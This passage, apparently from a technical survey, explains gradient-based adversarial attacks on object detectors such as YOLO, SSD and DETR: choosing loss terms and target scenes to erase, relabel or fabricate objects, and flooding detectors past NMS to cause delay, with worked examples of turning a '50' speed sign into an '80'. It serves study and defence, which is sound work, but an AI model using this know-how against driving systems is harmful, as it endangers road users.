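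The word "target" is also confusing because in machine learning it can mean the label with which the loss compares a prediction. The "target generator" of Nader and colleagues produces targets in this sense, namely the pseudo-labels, and doesn't involve a false scene. They also don't state the step size, the number of steps or whether they clip the total perturbation to a limit. If they applied ε at every step without such clipping, their iterative attack could change a pixel by several times ε, and part of its advantage over FGSM would come from the larger perturbation.

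### An early test on steering models

Deng and colleagues compared iterative targeted FGSM with four other attacks on networks that steer a car. Such a network takes a road image and returns a single number, the steering angle, between −1 and 1. Since the network has no classes to target, a targeted attack aims for the original angle plus a chosen deviation. An attack counted as successful if it changed the angle by more than 0.3.

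One study trained three networks on road images from the Udacity dataset and attacked them with full access to the weights. Iterative targeted FGSM, with ε set to 0.01 and five steps, succeeded on 59.2% of images against Epoch, 31.8% against Nvidia's DAVE-2 and 16.2% against an adapted VGG16, an average of 36%. The other four attacks averaged 98%. Two of them used the optimiser Adam to search for a perturbation, and the other two trained a separate network to generate one.

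Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the method, because it only adds the signs of gradients. The settings could also explain it. If 0.01 was the limit on the total change, each pixel could change by at most about 2.6 levels out of 255. If it was the size of each step, the total could reach about 13 levels over five steps. The limit for the generated perturbations was 0.3, or about 77 levels, 6 to 30 times as much. The attack that optimised a perturbation for each image could take up to 100 steps instead of five, and it added 0.10 to 0.24 seconds per image, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 seconds for iterative targeted FGSM.

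One illustrated example supports Deng and colleagues' reading. Iterative targeted FGSM moved the angle by only 0.07 on that image, although they describe its perturbation as a large distortion. But one image isn't enough to tell whether the method or its settings caused the small change, and a fair comparison would give every attack the same limit and number of steps. The 36% shows that five small steps often failed to turn these networks by 0.3, but not that the method is weak in general. It also provides little evidence about detectors, which report a sign whenever any one of thousands of scores crosses a threshold.

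### A target for a detector is a whole scene

A detector's loss scores every candidate, so the target has to be a complete list of objects with their boxes and labels. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines the target this way in its attacks on YOLOv3 and SSD, another one-stage detector. The loss assigns each listed object to specific candidates based on its centre position and its overlap with the preset anchor boxes. All remaining candidates should contain no object.

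The attack therefore also pushes the detector to miss any real object left off the list. Suppose a camera image shows one "speed limit 50" sign and the attacker wants to add a false "80" further down the road. If the list contains only the "80", the loss treats the candidates around the real sign as background, which pushes the detector to miss the "50". To keep it, the attacker must list both signs. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the detector still finds a person and a car in pictures where an attack relabels stop signs as umbrellas, because the target scene still contains them.

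The attacks in *TOG* used ten steps of about 2 levels with a limit of about 8. On everyday photographs, Chow and colleagues reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 83.43% to 0.31% when they targeted an empty scene. When they targeted the same boxes with wrong labels, mAP fell to 4.58% using the second most likely label for each object and to 1.73% using the least likely one. These figures measure damage and do not show how often the attacker got the intended scene, because a relabelling attack that deleted every box would also bring mAP close to zero.

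### True labels, pseudo-labels or a composed scene

The attacker's list of objects can be true labels, pseudo-labels or a composed scene, which is usually an edited version of the pseudo-labels. The attack raises the loss on true labels or pseudo-labels because they describe the detections the attacker wants to destroy. A composed scene normally describes the output the attacker wants, so the attack lowers the loss.

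| Scene given to the loss | Direction | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| True signs | Raise | Any error |
| Detector's own output | Raise | Any change to that output |
| Own output, with "50" changed to "80" | Lower | An "80" in place of the "50" |
| Own output plus a false sign | Lower | An extra sign at a chosen place |
| Empty scene | Lower | No signs reported |
| Empty scene | Raise | Many false signs |

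The last row is an exception because the attacker composes an empty scene to move away from it. Chow and colleagues used this version in their second paper. Their earlier paper, *TOG*, produced false objects by raising the loss on the detector's own output. Both versions raise the scores of background candidates, but the *TOG* version also lowers the scores of the real objects.

True labels suit benchmarks, where every attack should face the same task. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) uses them to define its untargeted attacks. They are not available for a live camera image, and they can make an attack less efficient. If the detector already misses a sign, giving it an objectness of 0.02, raising the loss for "sign" gives that candidate a weight of 0.98, so the attack keeps trying to suppress a sign that the detector already misses. This may explain a footnote in *Towards Generic and Controllable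 Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023), which tests its attack with true labels for comparison but reports better results with the detector's clean predictions.

Pseudo-labels need only one extra pass through the detector, but they repeat its mistakes. With the cutoff of 0.5 that Nader and colleagues used, a distant sign with a score of 0.45 counts as background, so raising the loss raises the sign's score and can make the detector report a real sign it would otherwise have missed.

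The attacker should also calculate the pseudo-labels once, from the clean image, and keep them for all the steps, as *TOG* does. If the attacker recalculated them after every step, false boxes created by the first step would become labels for the second, and the second step would then alter the image to remove those boxes. Nader and colleagues describe repeating the whole process with the altered image as input, but they don't specify whether they kept the pseudo-labels or recalculated them.

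On an empty road there are no pseudo-labels, so every candidate counts as background and raising the loss can only push scores up. An untargeted attack with pseudo-labels is then the same calculation as the attack in the last row of the table, even if the attacker did not intend to create false signs.

A composed scene gives the attacker the most control but takes the most work. On video, the list has to change from frame to frame, because a convincing false sign must grow and move toward the edge of the image as the car approaches. An attacker who wants an empty scene can use the same empty list for every frame.

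## Which part of the detector's loss the attack uses

Besides a list of objects and a direction, the attacker must choose a loss. A detector's training loss is the sum of objectness, class and box-position errors, and the attacker can follow the gradient of the whole sum or of a single term. This choice can matter more than the perturbation limit. In Choi and Tian's YOLOv4 experiments, attacking the objectness term with ε = 2 did more than four times as much damage as attacking the class term with ε = 8.

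### The terms of a YOLO loss

An attack on a classifier only has to change class probabilities. An attack on a detector has to control box confidences and class probabilities for every box in every grid cell, as *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) points out. The loss contains a term for each of these outputs. In *TOG*, Chow and colleagues write the YOLOv3 loss as

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \lambda_{\text{noobj}} L_{\text{noobj}} + \lambda_{\text{box}} L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{cls}},$$

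where each λ is a fixed weight. Candidate $i$ has an objectness $C_i$ and a score $p_{i,k}$ for each class $k$. A matching rule picks the candidates that should report each listed object. For these candidates $m_i$ is 1, and for all others it is 0. With $y_i$ for the listed class, three of the terms are

$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_i m_i \ln C_i, \qquad L_{\text{noobj}} = -\sum_i (1 - m_i) \ln(1 - C_i),$$

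$$L_{\text{cls}} = -\sum_i m_i \Big[\ln p_{i,y_i} + \sum_{k \neq y_i} \ln(1 - p_{i,k})\Big].$$

The box term adds up the squared errors in the centre coordinates and in the square roots of the width and height, again only where $m_i$ is 1. YOLOv4 instead uses 1 − IoU plus penalties for the distance between the predicted and true centres and for the difference in aspect ratio.

The factor $m_i$ determines how much of the image each term covers. Suppose the rule matches three of YOLOX's 8,400 candidates to the "speed limit 50" sign. Then only those three enter the object, class and box terms, while the other 8,397 enter the no-object term.

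Raising each term tends to cause a different failure. Take the earlier candidate, with an objectness of 0.96 and a score of 0.93 for "50", and a confidence threshold of 0.25. The values after the attack are invented:

| Term raised | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Objectness of the sign falls to 0.20 | Score 0.96 → 0.20 × 0.93 = 0.19, so the detector misses the sign |
| No-object | Objectness over the sky rises to 0.60, with a class score of 0.70 | Score 0.42, so the detector reports a false sign |
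| Class | "50" falls to 0.20 and "80" rises to 0.70 | Score 0.67, so the detector reports an "80" |
| Box | The box moves 8 pixels sideways | IoU 0.67, so the box is right or wrong depending on the chosen minimum |

Attacking the class term of the loss makes the detector mislabel the sign rather than miss it, because that term includes every class. Increasing the term lowers the score for "50" and raises the scores for all the other speed limits.

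Position errors are the hardest to turn into a failure. With an IoU minimum of 0.5, a 40-pixel box has to move more than 13 pixels, a third of its width, before it counts as wrong. Even a shift that large doesn't affect a car that uses only the label.

### Conflicts between the terms

All the loss terms depend on the same pixels through the same early layers, so a change that raises one term can lower another. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared the gradients of the class and box terms in SSD's loss for each pixel value of an image. The gradients covered different ranges and often pointed in different directions.

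Where the gradients of two loss terms have opposite signs, the step takes the sign of the one with the larger magnitude, as with the two candidates in the four-pixel example. An attack on the full loss can therefore be close to an attack on only the term with the largest gradient.

The class and box losses conflict only partly. Zhang and Wang found that one step on either loss made both the labels and the boxes less accurate. They attribute this to the shared layers, since errors there affect every output.

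They also made many altered versions of one image, starting from random points within the limit, and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. The versions computed from the class loss and those from the box loss formed two partly overlapping regions. Choi and Tian repeated this for YOLOv4 on a driving image. The class and box regions did not overlap, but the objectness region lay between them and overlapped both. They took this as a sign that an attack on objectness can damage all three outputs at once. The plot is weak evidence, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but not larger distances, and it covers only one image.

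### Choi and Tian's measurements

The measured damage is stronger evidence. Choi and Tian trained YOLOv4 on two datasets. The first, KITTI, has 7,481 labelled driving images, which they split evenly between training and testing. The second, a traffic subset of COCO (a large collection of everyday photographs), has 71,536 training and 3,028 test images in eight classes, including stop signs and traffic lights.

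They attacked each detector with FGSM and with ten PGD steps of 1 level, at limits from 2 to 8. Each attack raised the objectness loss, the class loss, the box loss or the sum of all three. A box counted as correct at an IoU of 0.5. On KITTI, where the clean mAP was 80.10%, the attacks cost this many percentage points:

| Attack | ε | Box | Class | All three | Objectness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
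| FGSM | 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 8.42 | 10.49 |
| FGSM | 4 | 3.20 | 3.15 | 13.88 | 16.85 |
| FGSM | 6 | 6.08 | 5.65 | 17.88 | 22.53 |
| FGSM | 8 | 10.44 | 9.65 | 22.04 | 27.31 |
| PGD | 2 | 1.22 | 0.87 | 42.44 | 42.64 |
| PGD | 4 | 4.11 | 2.64 | 51.47 | 51.67 |
| PGD | 6 | 7.00 | 5.91 | 54.17 | 54.39 |
| PGD | 8 | 10.66 | 9.59 | 55.48 | 55.83 |

On the traffic subset of COCO, attacking the objectness loss again lowered mAP the most, closely followed by attacking the full loss. From a clean mAP of 66.10%, PGD at ε = 8 lowered mAP by 47.08 points using the objectness loss and 46.88 using the full loss, but by only 3.58 using the class loss and 3.24 using the box-position loss. The corresponding drops for FGSM were 12.45, 12.33, 3.22 and 3.30 points.

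Repeating the step doubled the damage from the objectness attack on KITTI at ε = 8 but added almost nothing to the class and box attacks. This is surprising because recalculating the gradient usually helps. One possible reason is that the untargeted form gives little weight to candidates that the detector still labels correctly with high confidence, so later steps may mostly affect candidates that are already mislabeled.

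Adding the class and box terms to the objectness loss never made the attack stronger. With FGSM on KITTI, it reduced the damage by 5.27 points at ε = 8, as would be expected if the terms' gradients conflict. With PGD, it reduced the damage by only 0.35 points, perhaps because the objectness error soon dominates the sum. On the COCO subset, the combined loss was nearly as effective as objectness alone even in a single step, so the conflict was probably weaker there.

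### Why objectness did the most damage

Choi and Tian suggest that classification and localisation both depend heavily on objectness. The confidence threshold does create such a dependence, since the detector discards a candidate with low objectness however good its label and position. But the score is the product of objectness and class score, so low class scores would remove the candidate just as well, and the dependence alone does not explain why the class attack had so little effect.

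Another explanation is that only the objectness loss includes the background candidates, so only an attack on objectness pushes them directly toward the threshold. In Choi and Tian's illustrated examples, the objectness attack produced many false boxes, and the class and box attacks produced far fewer.

SSD has no objectness score. Its class scores include a "background" class, so the class term determines whether there is an object. Zhang and Wang reduced SSD's mAP from 72.1% to 1.5% by attacking only the class loss at ε = 8. This result fits both explanations, because SSD's class term serves as its objectness term and also covers the background.

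An attack on SSD's box loss reduced mAP to 0.0%, so the weakness of the box-loss attack on YOLOv4 is not a general property of detectors. The box loss does not directly determine whether there is an object, and it covers only the matched candidates. These limits might explain the YOLOv4 result, but they do not fit the SSD result. The two experiments used different detectors, images and box losses, so they do not show which difference mattered.

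Class scores were also enough for Dense Adversary Generation, the 2017 method from which many later attacks on detectors developed. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, applied it to the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. They gave each proposed region $n$ a random wrong label $l'_n$ in addition to its correct label $l_n$, and then lowered

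$$\sum_n \big[f_{l_n} - f_{l'_n}\big],$$

where $f$ is the raw score for a class. After each step, they dropped the regions that the network already misclassified and recalculated the gradient, up to 150 times. One version of the detector fell from an mAP of 69.14% to 5.92%. When they shuffled the same perturbation at random, mAP stayed at 68.68%, so the pattern caused the damage rather than the amount of noise.

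Xie and colleagues also showed that the attack grew stronger as it included more proposals. If they attacked only the usual 300 or so per image, the altered image could produce new proposals that the network still classified correctly. They therefore loosened the NMS step that filters the proposals, which raised the number to about 3,000.

More recent work on printed patches supports the idea that the best target is whichever score separates objects from background. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) trained patches to hide products from checkout cameras. Targeting objectness worked well against YOLOv5, while targeting the class score worked well against Faster R-CNN. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested patches computed on YOLOv3 for driving scenes. A loss based only on box overlap brought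 no benefit, but combining overlap with the scores helped the patches work on other detectors.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses perturbations to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a detector. When the perturbation raised the full loss of YOLOv5, most of the increase came from the class term. The YOLOv5 it describes has separate branches for class and position, which fits YOLOv5u, the version without objectness. In that version, the class term also has to separate objects from background, so the increase may reflect missed objects as well as confused classes.

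The same paper compares the full loss with the class loss alone. The class loss gave measurably better results against backdoors that change labels, but only marginally better ones against backdoors that make objects disappear.

To erase or create signs, an attack would naturally target objectness in YOLOX and YOLOv4, and the class scores in newer YOLO models without objectness.

### Erasing, relabelling and creating objects

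TOG, short for "targeted objectness gradient", combines a choice of loss with a choice of target. If the target is an empty scene, $m_i$ is 0 for every candidate and three of the four terms vanish:

$$L(x, \varnothing) = -\lambda_{\text{noobj}} \sum_i \ln(1 - C_i).$$

Lowering this loss pushes every objectness score down and erases objects, while raising it pushes every score up and creates them. The full loss and the objectness loss give the same steps here because the sign function discards the positive factor λ. Consistent with this, YOLOv3's mAP fell to 0.31% when Chow and colleagues erased objects with the full loss in *TOG*, and to 0.32% when they used only the objectness loss in their second paper.

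Changing the loss made more difference for attacks that create false objects. Raising the full loss on the detector's own output, as in *TOG*, reduced mAP to 1.41% for YOLOv3 and 8.34% for the larger SSD model. Raising the objectness loss on an empty scene reduced it to 0.25% and 0.50%, respectively. The simpler loss probably works better because the attack no longer uses part of the perturbation to suppress real objects and move their boxes.

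To relabel a sign, the attacker needs the full loss. The class term pushes the prediction toward the new label, while the objectness and box terms keep the box in place. If the attacker used only the class term, objectness could fall.

Chow and colleagues also counted boxes and labels to check whether the attacks worked as intended. Across confidence thresholds, the erasing attack left far fewer boxes than on clean images, the creating attack produced far more, and the relabelling attacks left the number almost unchanged. When the relabelling target was the least likely label, nearly every object kept its box but lost its correct label, and fewer than 80% got the target label. In the speed-sign example, forcing some wrong speed limit would be easier than forcing a particular one.

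Transformer detectors, which relate distant parts of an image through attention, usually have no objectness score either. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of them using only class and box losses. To erase objects, they lowered the loss measured against an empty scene. To create false objects, they took all the detector's predictions on the clean image, including the very weak ones, set each score to 1, and lowered the loss measured against those predictions.

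The choice of target again had a large effect. On the AlignDETR detector, the untargeted attack reduced mAP from 51.4% to 18.1%, the erasing attack to 1.6% and the creating attack to 1.4%. The erasing attack was stronger than the untargeted one on eleven of the twelve detectors.

An attack can target a detector's internal calculations instead of its output loss. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) disrupts the attention inside DETR, an early transformer detector. With ten steps at ε = 8, it reduced mAP from 42.1% to 0.97%, while the untargeted attack of Yahn and colleagues left mAP at about 4%. The detector is nearly useless after either attack, so the gain matters mainly for attackers who must use a smaller perturbation.

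Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, raise a different objection to choosing a term for the whole image. They argue that Choi and Tian's method ignores individual boxes and so places noise inaccurately when there are several objects. Their attack uses the gradient of the summed loss but changes only pixels inside the detected boxes, in proportion to that gradient. It stops when no boxes remain or the distortion reaches a set amount. They report success rates of up to 100% with full access to the detectors, which included YOLOv8.

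Restricting the changes to the boxes keeps the rest of the image clean, but pixels outside the boxes can also be useful to an attacker. Yahn and colleagues let their attack learn which pixels to emphasise, and in one image these included the sky above a boat. The restriction also rules out attacks on an empty road, where there are no boxes.

### Placing a false object

An attack that raises every objectness score gives the attacker little control over what appears or where. For a chosen object, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, bypass the output loss and copy internal features from another picture. The attack works as follows:

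1. **Guide image.** Run a picture that contains the desired object, such as a bus, through the detector and record its feature maps.
2. **Weights.** Give more weight to feature channels that raise the score for "bus" and to places where the features respond strongly.
3. **Steps.** Change the victim image by signed steps so that its weighted features approach those of the guide image, and clip the total change to ε.

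The loss is the weighted squared distance between the two sets of features:

$$L = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_i \big|w_i \cdot (v_i^{\text{adv}} - v_i^{\text{guide}})\big|^2,$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the feature map, $v_i$ is channel $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The comparison goes position by position, so the false object should appear about where the real one stood in the guide image.

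With 80 steps at ε = 16, the attack made YOLOv5 report the chosen object in 99.8% of attempts on COCO images. The success rate was 96.1% at ε = 8 and 48.3% at ε = 4. On images from BDD100K, a driving dataset, the rate at ε = 16 was 98.3%. Zhang and colleagues also adapted TOG to raise the objectness score and the desired class score together, and that version succeeded in only 0.2% of attempts on either dataset. They argue that the two scores may require conflicting changes because YOLOv5 calculates them in the same output layer.

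That explanation is doubtful, because another attack succeeds by raising the same two scores. *Adversarial Detection* (2022) attacks YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 by maximising the product of objectness and class probability, $C_i\,p_{i,k}$. To create one object of class $k$, it raises the largest product among the candidates. To create several, it raises the sum of the products. It produced at least one false box in about 90% of images within about 20 iterations. Its test is easier to pass than that of Zhang and colleagues, and the detectors differ, but their near-zero rate may still come from how they adapted TOG rather than from a basic conflict between the two scores.

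*Adversarial Detection* controls the position with a mask. The attacker draws a rectangle, and the program adds the perturbation only inside it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + M \cdot \delta,$$

where $M$ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 elsewhere. The rectangle has to be large enough. At the settings the paper recommends, 64 by 64 pixels worked well, 32 by 32 often failed and anything smaller than 16 by 16 did not work. In the detector's input of 416 by 416 pixels, a 64-pixel square covers 2.4% of the image.

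Both attacks can reuse a perturbation across images. Zhang and colleagues computed one perturbation for a set of driving images and then added it to 200 new ones. YOLOv5 output the chosen object in 97.4% of attempts, although the objects were vehicles and people rather than signs. In *Adversarial Detection*, one iteration took 41 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, and creating one box from scratch took about 300 milliseconds on average, which is about nine frames of video at 30 frames per second. On video, the attack therefore starts each frame with the previous frame's perturbation and adjusts it.

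## Why the attack produces boxes around nothing

An attacker can produce a false sign without planning to. Nader and colleagues only raised the loss on their detector's own output, and the detector then produced several wrong boxes. Choi and Tian saw many false boxes on driving images after attacking the objectness loss.

Nearly all the candidates in a detector's loss lie over background, where the right answer is "no object", so making the output worse mostly means raising those candidates' object scores. The scores start close to zero, but repeated steps can raise them past the threshold, and NMS keeps any box that does not overlap a stronger one. Neither paper traces this process, but the code for the loss and the filters is public, and most of the mechanism can be worked out from it with some arithmetic. Tests on other detectors provide a partial check.

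### Almost every term is a background term

Megvii's training code for YOLOX applies binary cross-entropy to the objectness $C_i$ of all 8,400 candidates and divides the sum by the number of matched candidates, $N$:

$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{matched}} \ln C_i + \sum_{\text{all others}} \ln(1 - C_i)\Big].$$

A candidate can match a sign only if the centre of its cell lies within 1.5 cell widths of the sign's centre, both horizontally and vertically. For a "50" sign centred at (404, 242), nine cells in each of the three grids qualify, which gives 27 candidates. The code then selects at most ten of them, with priority to those whose boxes and labels fit best. In an image with one sign, at least 8,390 candidates therefore count as background.

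YOLOX gives every background term the same weight as a matched one. Dividing the loss by $N$ doesn't change the gradient's signs, which the attack uses. On an empty road, all 8,400 terms are background terms and $N$ would be zero, so the code uses 1 instead.

When the pseudo-labels mark only the real sign, raising this loss lowers the objectness of the candidates matched to it and increases the objectness of all the others. Lowering the loss would do the opposite and make false boxes unlikely. The false boxes that Nader and colleagues found are therefore further evidence that the minus sign in their printed formula is a mistake.

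The matches can change during the attack because Megvii's code bases them on the current predictions. If a step lowers the objectness of a matched candidate far enough, a neighbour may replace it. The first candidate then counts as background and the attack raises its score again, so an attack on YOLOX can partly undo its own progress against the real sign. A candidate over the sky, far from every listed sign, can never match one, so the attack always pushes its score up.

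### How a background score climbs

A candidate's objectness $p$ comes from a raw score $z$ through the logistic function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The loss of a background candidate and its slope in the raw score are therefore

$$-\ln(1-p) = \ln(1 + e^z), \qquad \frac{d}{dz}\ln(1+e^z) = \frac{e^z}{1+e^z} = p.$$

A background candidate with an objectness of 0.001 has a slope of 0.001. A matched candidate at 0.96 has a slope of 0.04 in the opposite direction, 40 times as large. But if all 8,390 background candidates are at 0.001, their slopes add up to 8.4, compared with 0.4 for ten matched candidates.

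A small slope does not by itself make the attack weak. If the image had only one candidate, a slope of 0.001 and a slope of 1 would give exactly the same step, since FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient. The slope matters when candidates need opposite changes to the same pixel. Up to a positive factor, the gradient of the objectness loss at pixel value $x_i$ is

$$\sum_{\text{background}} p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} \;-\; \sum_{\text{matched}} (1-p_k) \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

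So $p_k$ is the weight of background candidate $k$ in deciding which way each pixel moves.

To pass a threshold of 0.25, an objectness of 0.001 has to rise from a raw score of −6.91 to −1.10, a distance of 5.81. The following table assumes, for illustration, that each small step raises the raw score by 1:

| Steps taken | Raw score | Objectness, and weight in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.91 | 0.001 |
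| 1 | −5.91 | 0.003 |
| 2 | −4.91 | 0.007 |
| 3 | −3.91 | 0.020 |
| 4 | −2.91 | 0.052 |
| 5 | −1.91 | 0.129 |
| 6 | −0.91 | 0.288 |

The first three steps together add less than 0.02 to the objectness, while the sixth alone adds 0.16. By then the candidate has nearly 300 times its original weight, so it outweighs a candidate still at 0.001 at most pixels where the two conflict.

A single large step can't use this growth because it takes its weights from the clean image, in which a candidate over a round hubcap might have an objectness of 0.01 and one over plain sky 0.001. Iterative FGSM recalculates the weights along with the gradients, so candidates that respond early have more influence on the later steps. The hubcap also starts closer to the threshold and needs a rise of only 3.5 to reach it. False boxes should therefore appear first in places that already look slightly like a sign.

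YOLOX multiplies objectness by the highest class score and keeps a box only if the product reaches the threshold. With an objectness of 0.288, the class score has to be at least 0.87 for the product to reach 0.25. YOLOX trains its class scores only on matched candidates, so training does not force them to be low over background, but the attack does not directly raise them there either. If the class score is 0.5, the objectness has to reach 0.5, which takes a rise of 6.9 in its logit. At the threshold of 0.8 that Nader and colleagues used for counting, the logit would have to rise by 8.3 even with a class score of 1.

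Cross-entropy also has a drawback for an attacker who wants as many boxes as possible. The slope keeps growing toward 1 after a candidate passes the threshold, so much of the perturbation goes into strengthening boxes that the detector already reports. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, avoided this with a loss that approximates the number of reported boxes. For a candidate with confidence $c$ and a threshold of 0.25, it adds

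$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-50(c - 0.25)}},$$

which is close to 0 below the threshold and close to 1 above it. Its slope in $c$ is 12.5 at the threshold and almost zero at a confidence of 0.9. It is also only about 0.002 at 0.05, so this loss concentrates on candidates that are nearly there.

In *DetectorDetective*, Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues built a tool that displays the internal maps of Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector whose first stage also computes objectness across the whole image. On a clean photograph of a kite, the fine-grained objectness map responded to the kite. After a PGD attack, it responded in scattered places across the nearly featureless sky, and the detector reported many objects there, including cars. This example shows background scores rising, though it is one photograph and a different kind of detector.

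### What NMS leaves in place

Once a false box passes the threshold, only NMS can remove it, and only if it overlaps a higher-scoring box. For two square boxes of width $w$, one offset horizontally by $d$,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w-d}{w+d}.$$

With Megvii's NMS limit of 0.45, both boxes survive if $d$ is at least 0.38 times $w$. Cells in the fine grid are 8 pixels apart, which gives these spacings:

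| Width of the boxes | Offset needed to survive | Spacing in cells | Boxes of one class that fit at this spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 7.6 pixels | 1 | 6,400 |
| 40 pixels | 15.2 pixels | 2 | 1,600 |
| 80 pixels | 30.3 pixels | 4 | 400 |

An attack can make the output useless without coming near these numbers. The table shows that NMS protects least when the boxes are small. At 20 pixels, the width of a small sign after resizing, even boxes from neighbouring cells survive.

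The detector scores neighbouring candidate boxes from much the same patch of the image, so a change that raises one score may raise several. When the scores of large neighbouring boxes rise together, non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces the count by keeping only the highest-scoring box in each cluster, and the detector reports scattered, separate boxes.

### Losses that treat background differently

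Other detectors give background candidates less weight in training. An attacker who reuses the training loss also reuses that weighting, so the prediction from the slope calculation differs for each design.

YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 multiply the background part of the objectness loss by a constant. With a constant of 0.5, the combined slope of the background candidates in the example drops from 8.4 to 4.2, still about ten times that of the matched ones. False boxes should therefore remain common, which is consistent with the many that Choi and Tian found on YOLOv4. On an empty road, the constant should make no difference.

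SSD has a background class in place of objectness, and its class probabilities add up to 1. If the background probability is $b$, the loss of a background candidate is $-\ln b$, and its slope with respect to the raw background score has size $1-b$. A candidate with a total object probability of 0.001 has a slope of 0.001, just as in YOLOX. Unlike YOLOX, SSD's training normally keeps only the background candidates with the highest loss, at most three for each matched candidate. With ten matched candidates, an attack on the unchanged training loss would push at most 30 background candidates per step. As their object scores rose, most of them would stay in the selection, so the attack should produce fewer but stronger false boxes. An attacker can avoid this limit by including all the background candidates in the loss.

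The results in *TOG* fit this prediction only loosely. When Chow and colleagues raised the loss on the detector's own output to create false objects, mAP fell to 7.34% and 8.34% for two sizes of SSD and to 1.41% and 3.37% for two versions of YOLOv3. SSD kept a slightly higher mAP, as the sampling would suggest. But it also scored higher under the erasing attack, at 5.58% and 9.90%, while both versions of YOLOv3 fell below 1%, so SSD may just have been harder to attack with those settings. In the paper's example image of a person riding a bicycle, the smaller SSD still reported many false boxes with high confidence.

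Focal loss changes the slope far more. It multiplies each background term by a power of the score, usually the square, so that training concentrates on difficult candidates. A YOLOX-style program on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, contains this form of it for background candidates:

$$L = -0.25\,p^2 \ln(1-p).$$

Leaving out the constant 0.25, the slope in the raw score is $p^3 - 2p^2(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, or about $3p^3$ when $p$ is small:

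| Score $p$ | Slope with cross-entropy | Slope with focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000000003 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000003 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

A candidate scored at 0.1 has 100 times the weight of one at 0.001 under cross-entropy, and nearly a million times the weight under focal loss. An attack on focal loss should therefore concentrate on the few places that already look like objects and give little weight to plain sky. If all the scores are similarly low, as on an empty road, the weights are similar too, and focal loss should hinder the attack much less. Rounding could still stop the attack, because 16-bit arithmetic turns a value such as 0.000000003 into zero, and a gradient of zero leaves the pixel unchanged.

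An attacker doesn't have to use the loss that trained the detector. RetinaNet, for example, is a one-stage detector trained with focal loss, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, filled its output with false boxes by using a loss of their own. This shows that training with focal loss does not prevent false boxes, but it does not show what happens when the attacker follows the gradient of the focal loss.

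YOLOv8 and later Ultralytics models have only class scores, so their class loss must also cover the background, where the target is zero for every class. With ten speed-limit classes, each background candidate adds ten terms to the loss, for a total of about 84,000, each with slope $p$. A false box also needs only one score above the threshold, instead of a high product of two scores, so these models should be at least as easy to fill with false boxes as YOLOX. Gu and colleagues raised the number of boxes that YOLO26 output on a street scene from 7 to 40 with ε = 8. This confirms that the model can be filled with false boxes, but it doesn't confirm the slope calculation, because they maximised an approximate box count instead of the training loss.

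### Attacks aimed at NMS

An attacker can also defeat NMS on purpose. Wang and colleagues raise the candidates' scores and shrink their boxes until they no longer overlap. Their preferred loss averages the following quantity over all the candidates of the attacked classes:

$$\Big(C_i \max_k p_{i,k} - 1\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\Big)^2,$$

where $w_i$ and $h_i$ are the width and height of the box and $W$ and $H$ those of the image. The first part is smallest when the final score is 1, and the second when the box has no area. Shrinking takes little change in the network's output, because YOLO models compute width as an exponential of a raw value. To halve a box from 40 to 20 pixels, that value only has to fall by 0.69, and neighbouring cells can then both keep their boxes.

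Wang and colleagues also tried two more elaborate losses. One measured the overlap of every pair of boxes, and the other shrank the boxes while pushing their centres apart. On ten images, the simple loss worked at least as often as either alternative at every attack strength. It was also the fastest, averaging 1,337 seconds per image compared with 2,376 for the pairwise loss, but that is still far too slow for live video.

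At least 90% of the boxes YOLOv3 reported were false at the lowest attack strength, and up to 99.9% were false at high strength. Changing the NMS limit between 0.5 and 0.95 barely helped. The attack also defeated soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. Wang and colleagues also computed images that each worked on YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet.

Some of these false boxes surround real objects. A shrunken duplicate on a real car counts as false because it no longer matches the car's true outline, so the 99.9% includes failures to merge boxes around real objects. Unlike a gradient-sign attack, this attack searches for a small total distortion without a fixed limit per pixel, and the distortion grew sharply at the higher strengths. Its figures are therefore weak evidence of what FGSM could do at ε = 4 or ε = 8.

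Gradient-sign attacks can get false boxes past NMS without shrinking any boxes, as long as the false ones lie far enough apart. Gu and colleagues added a term to their loss that rewards a wider spread of the likely boxes' centres across the image.

### Flooding a detector to slow it down

A flood of boxes also takes time to process. NMS compares boxes in pairs, and if it finds none to delete, $n$ boxes require

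$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. Ten boxes need 45 comparisons, while 8,400 need about 35 million. A car that must process 30 images per second has 33 milliseconds for each one, so an attacker could do harm through delay alone, even if every real sign kept its box.

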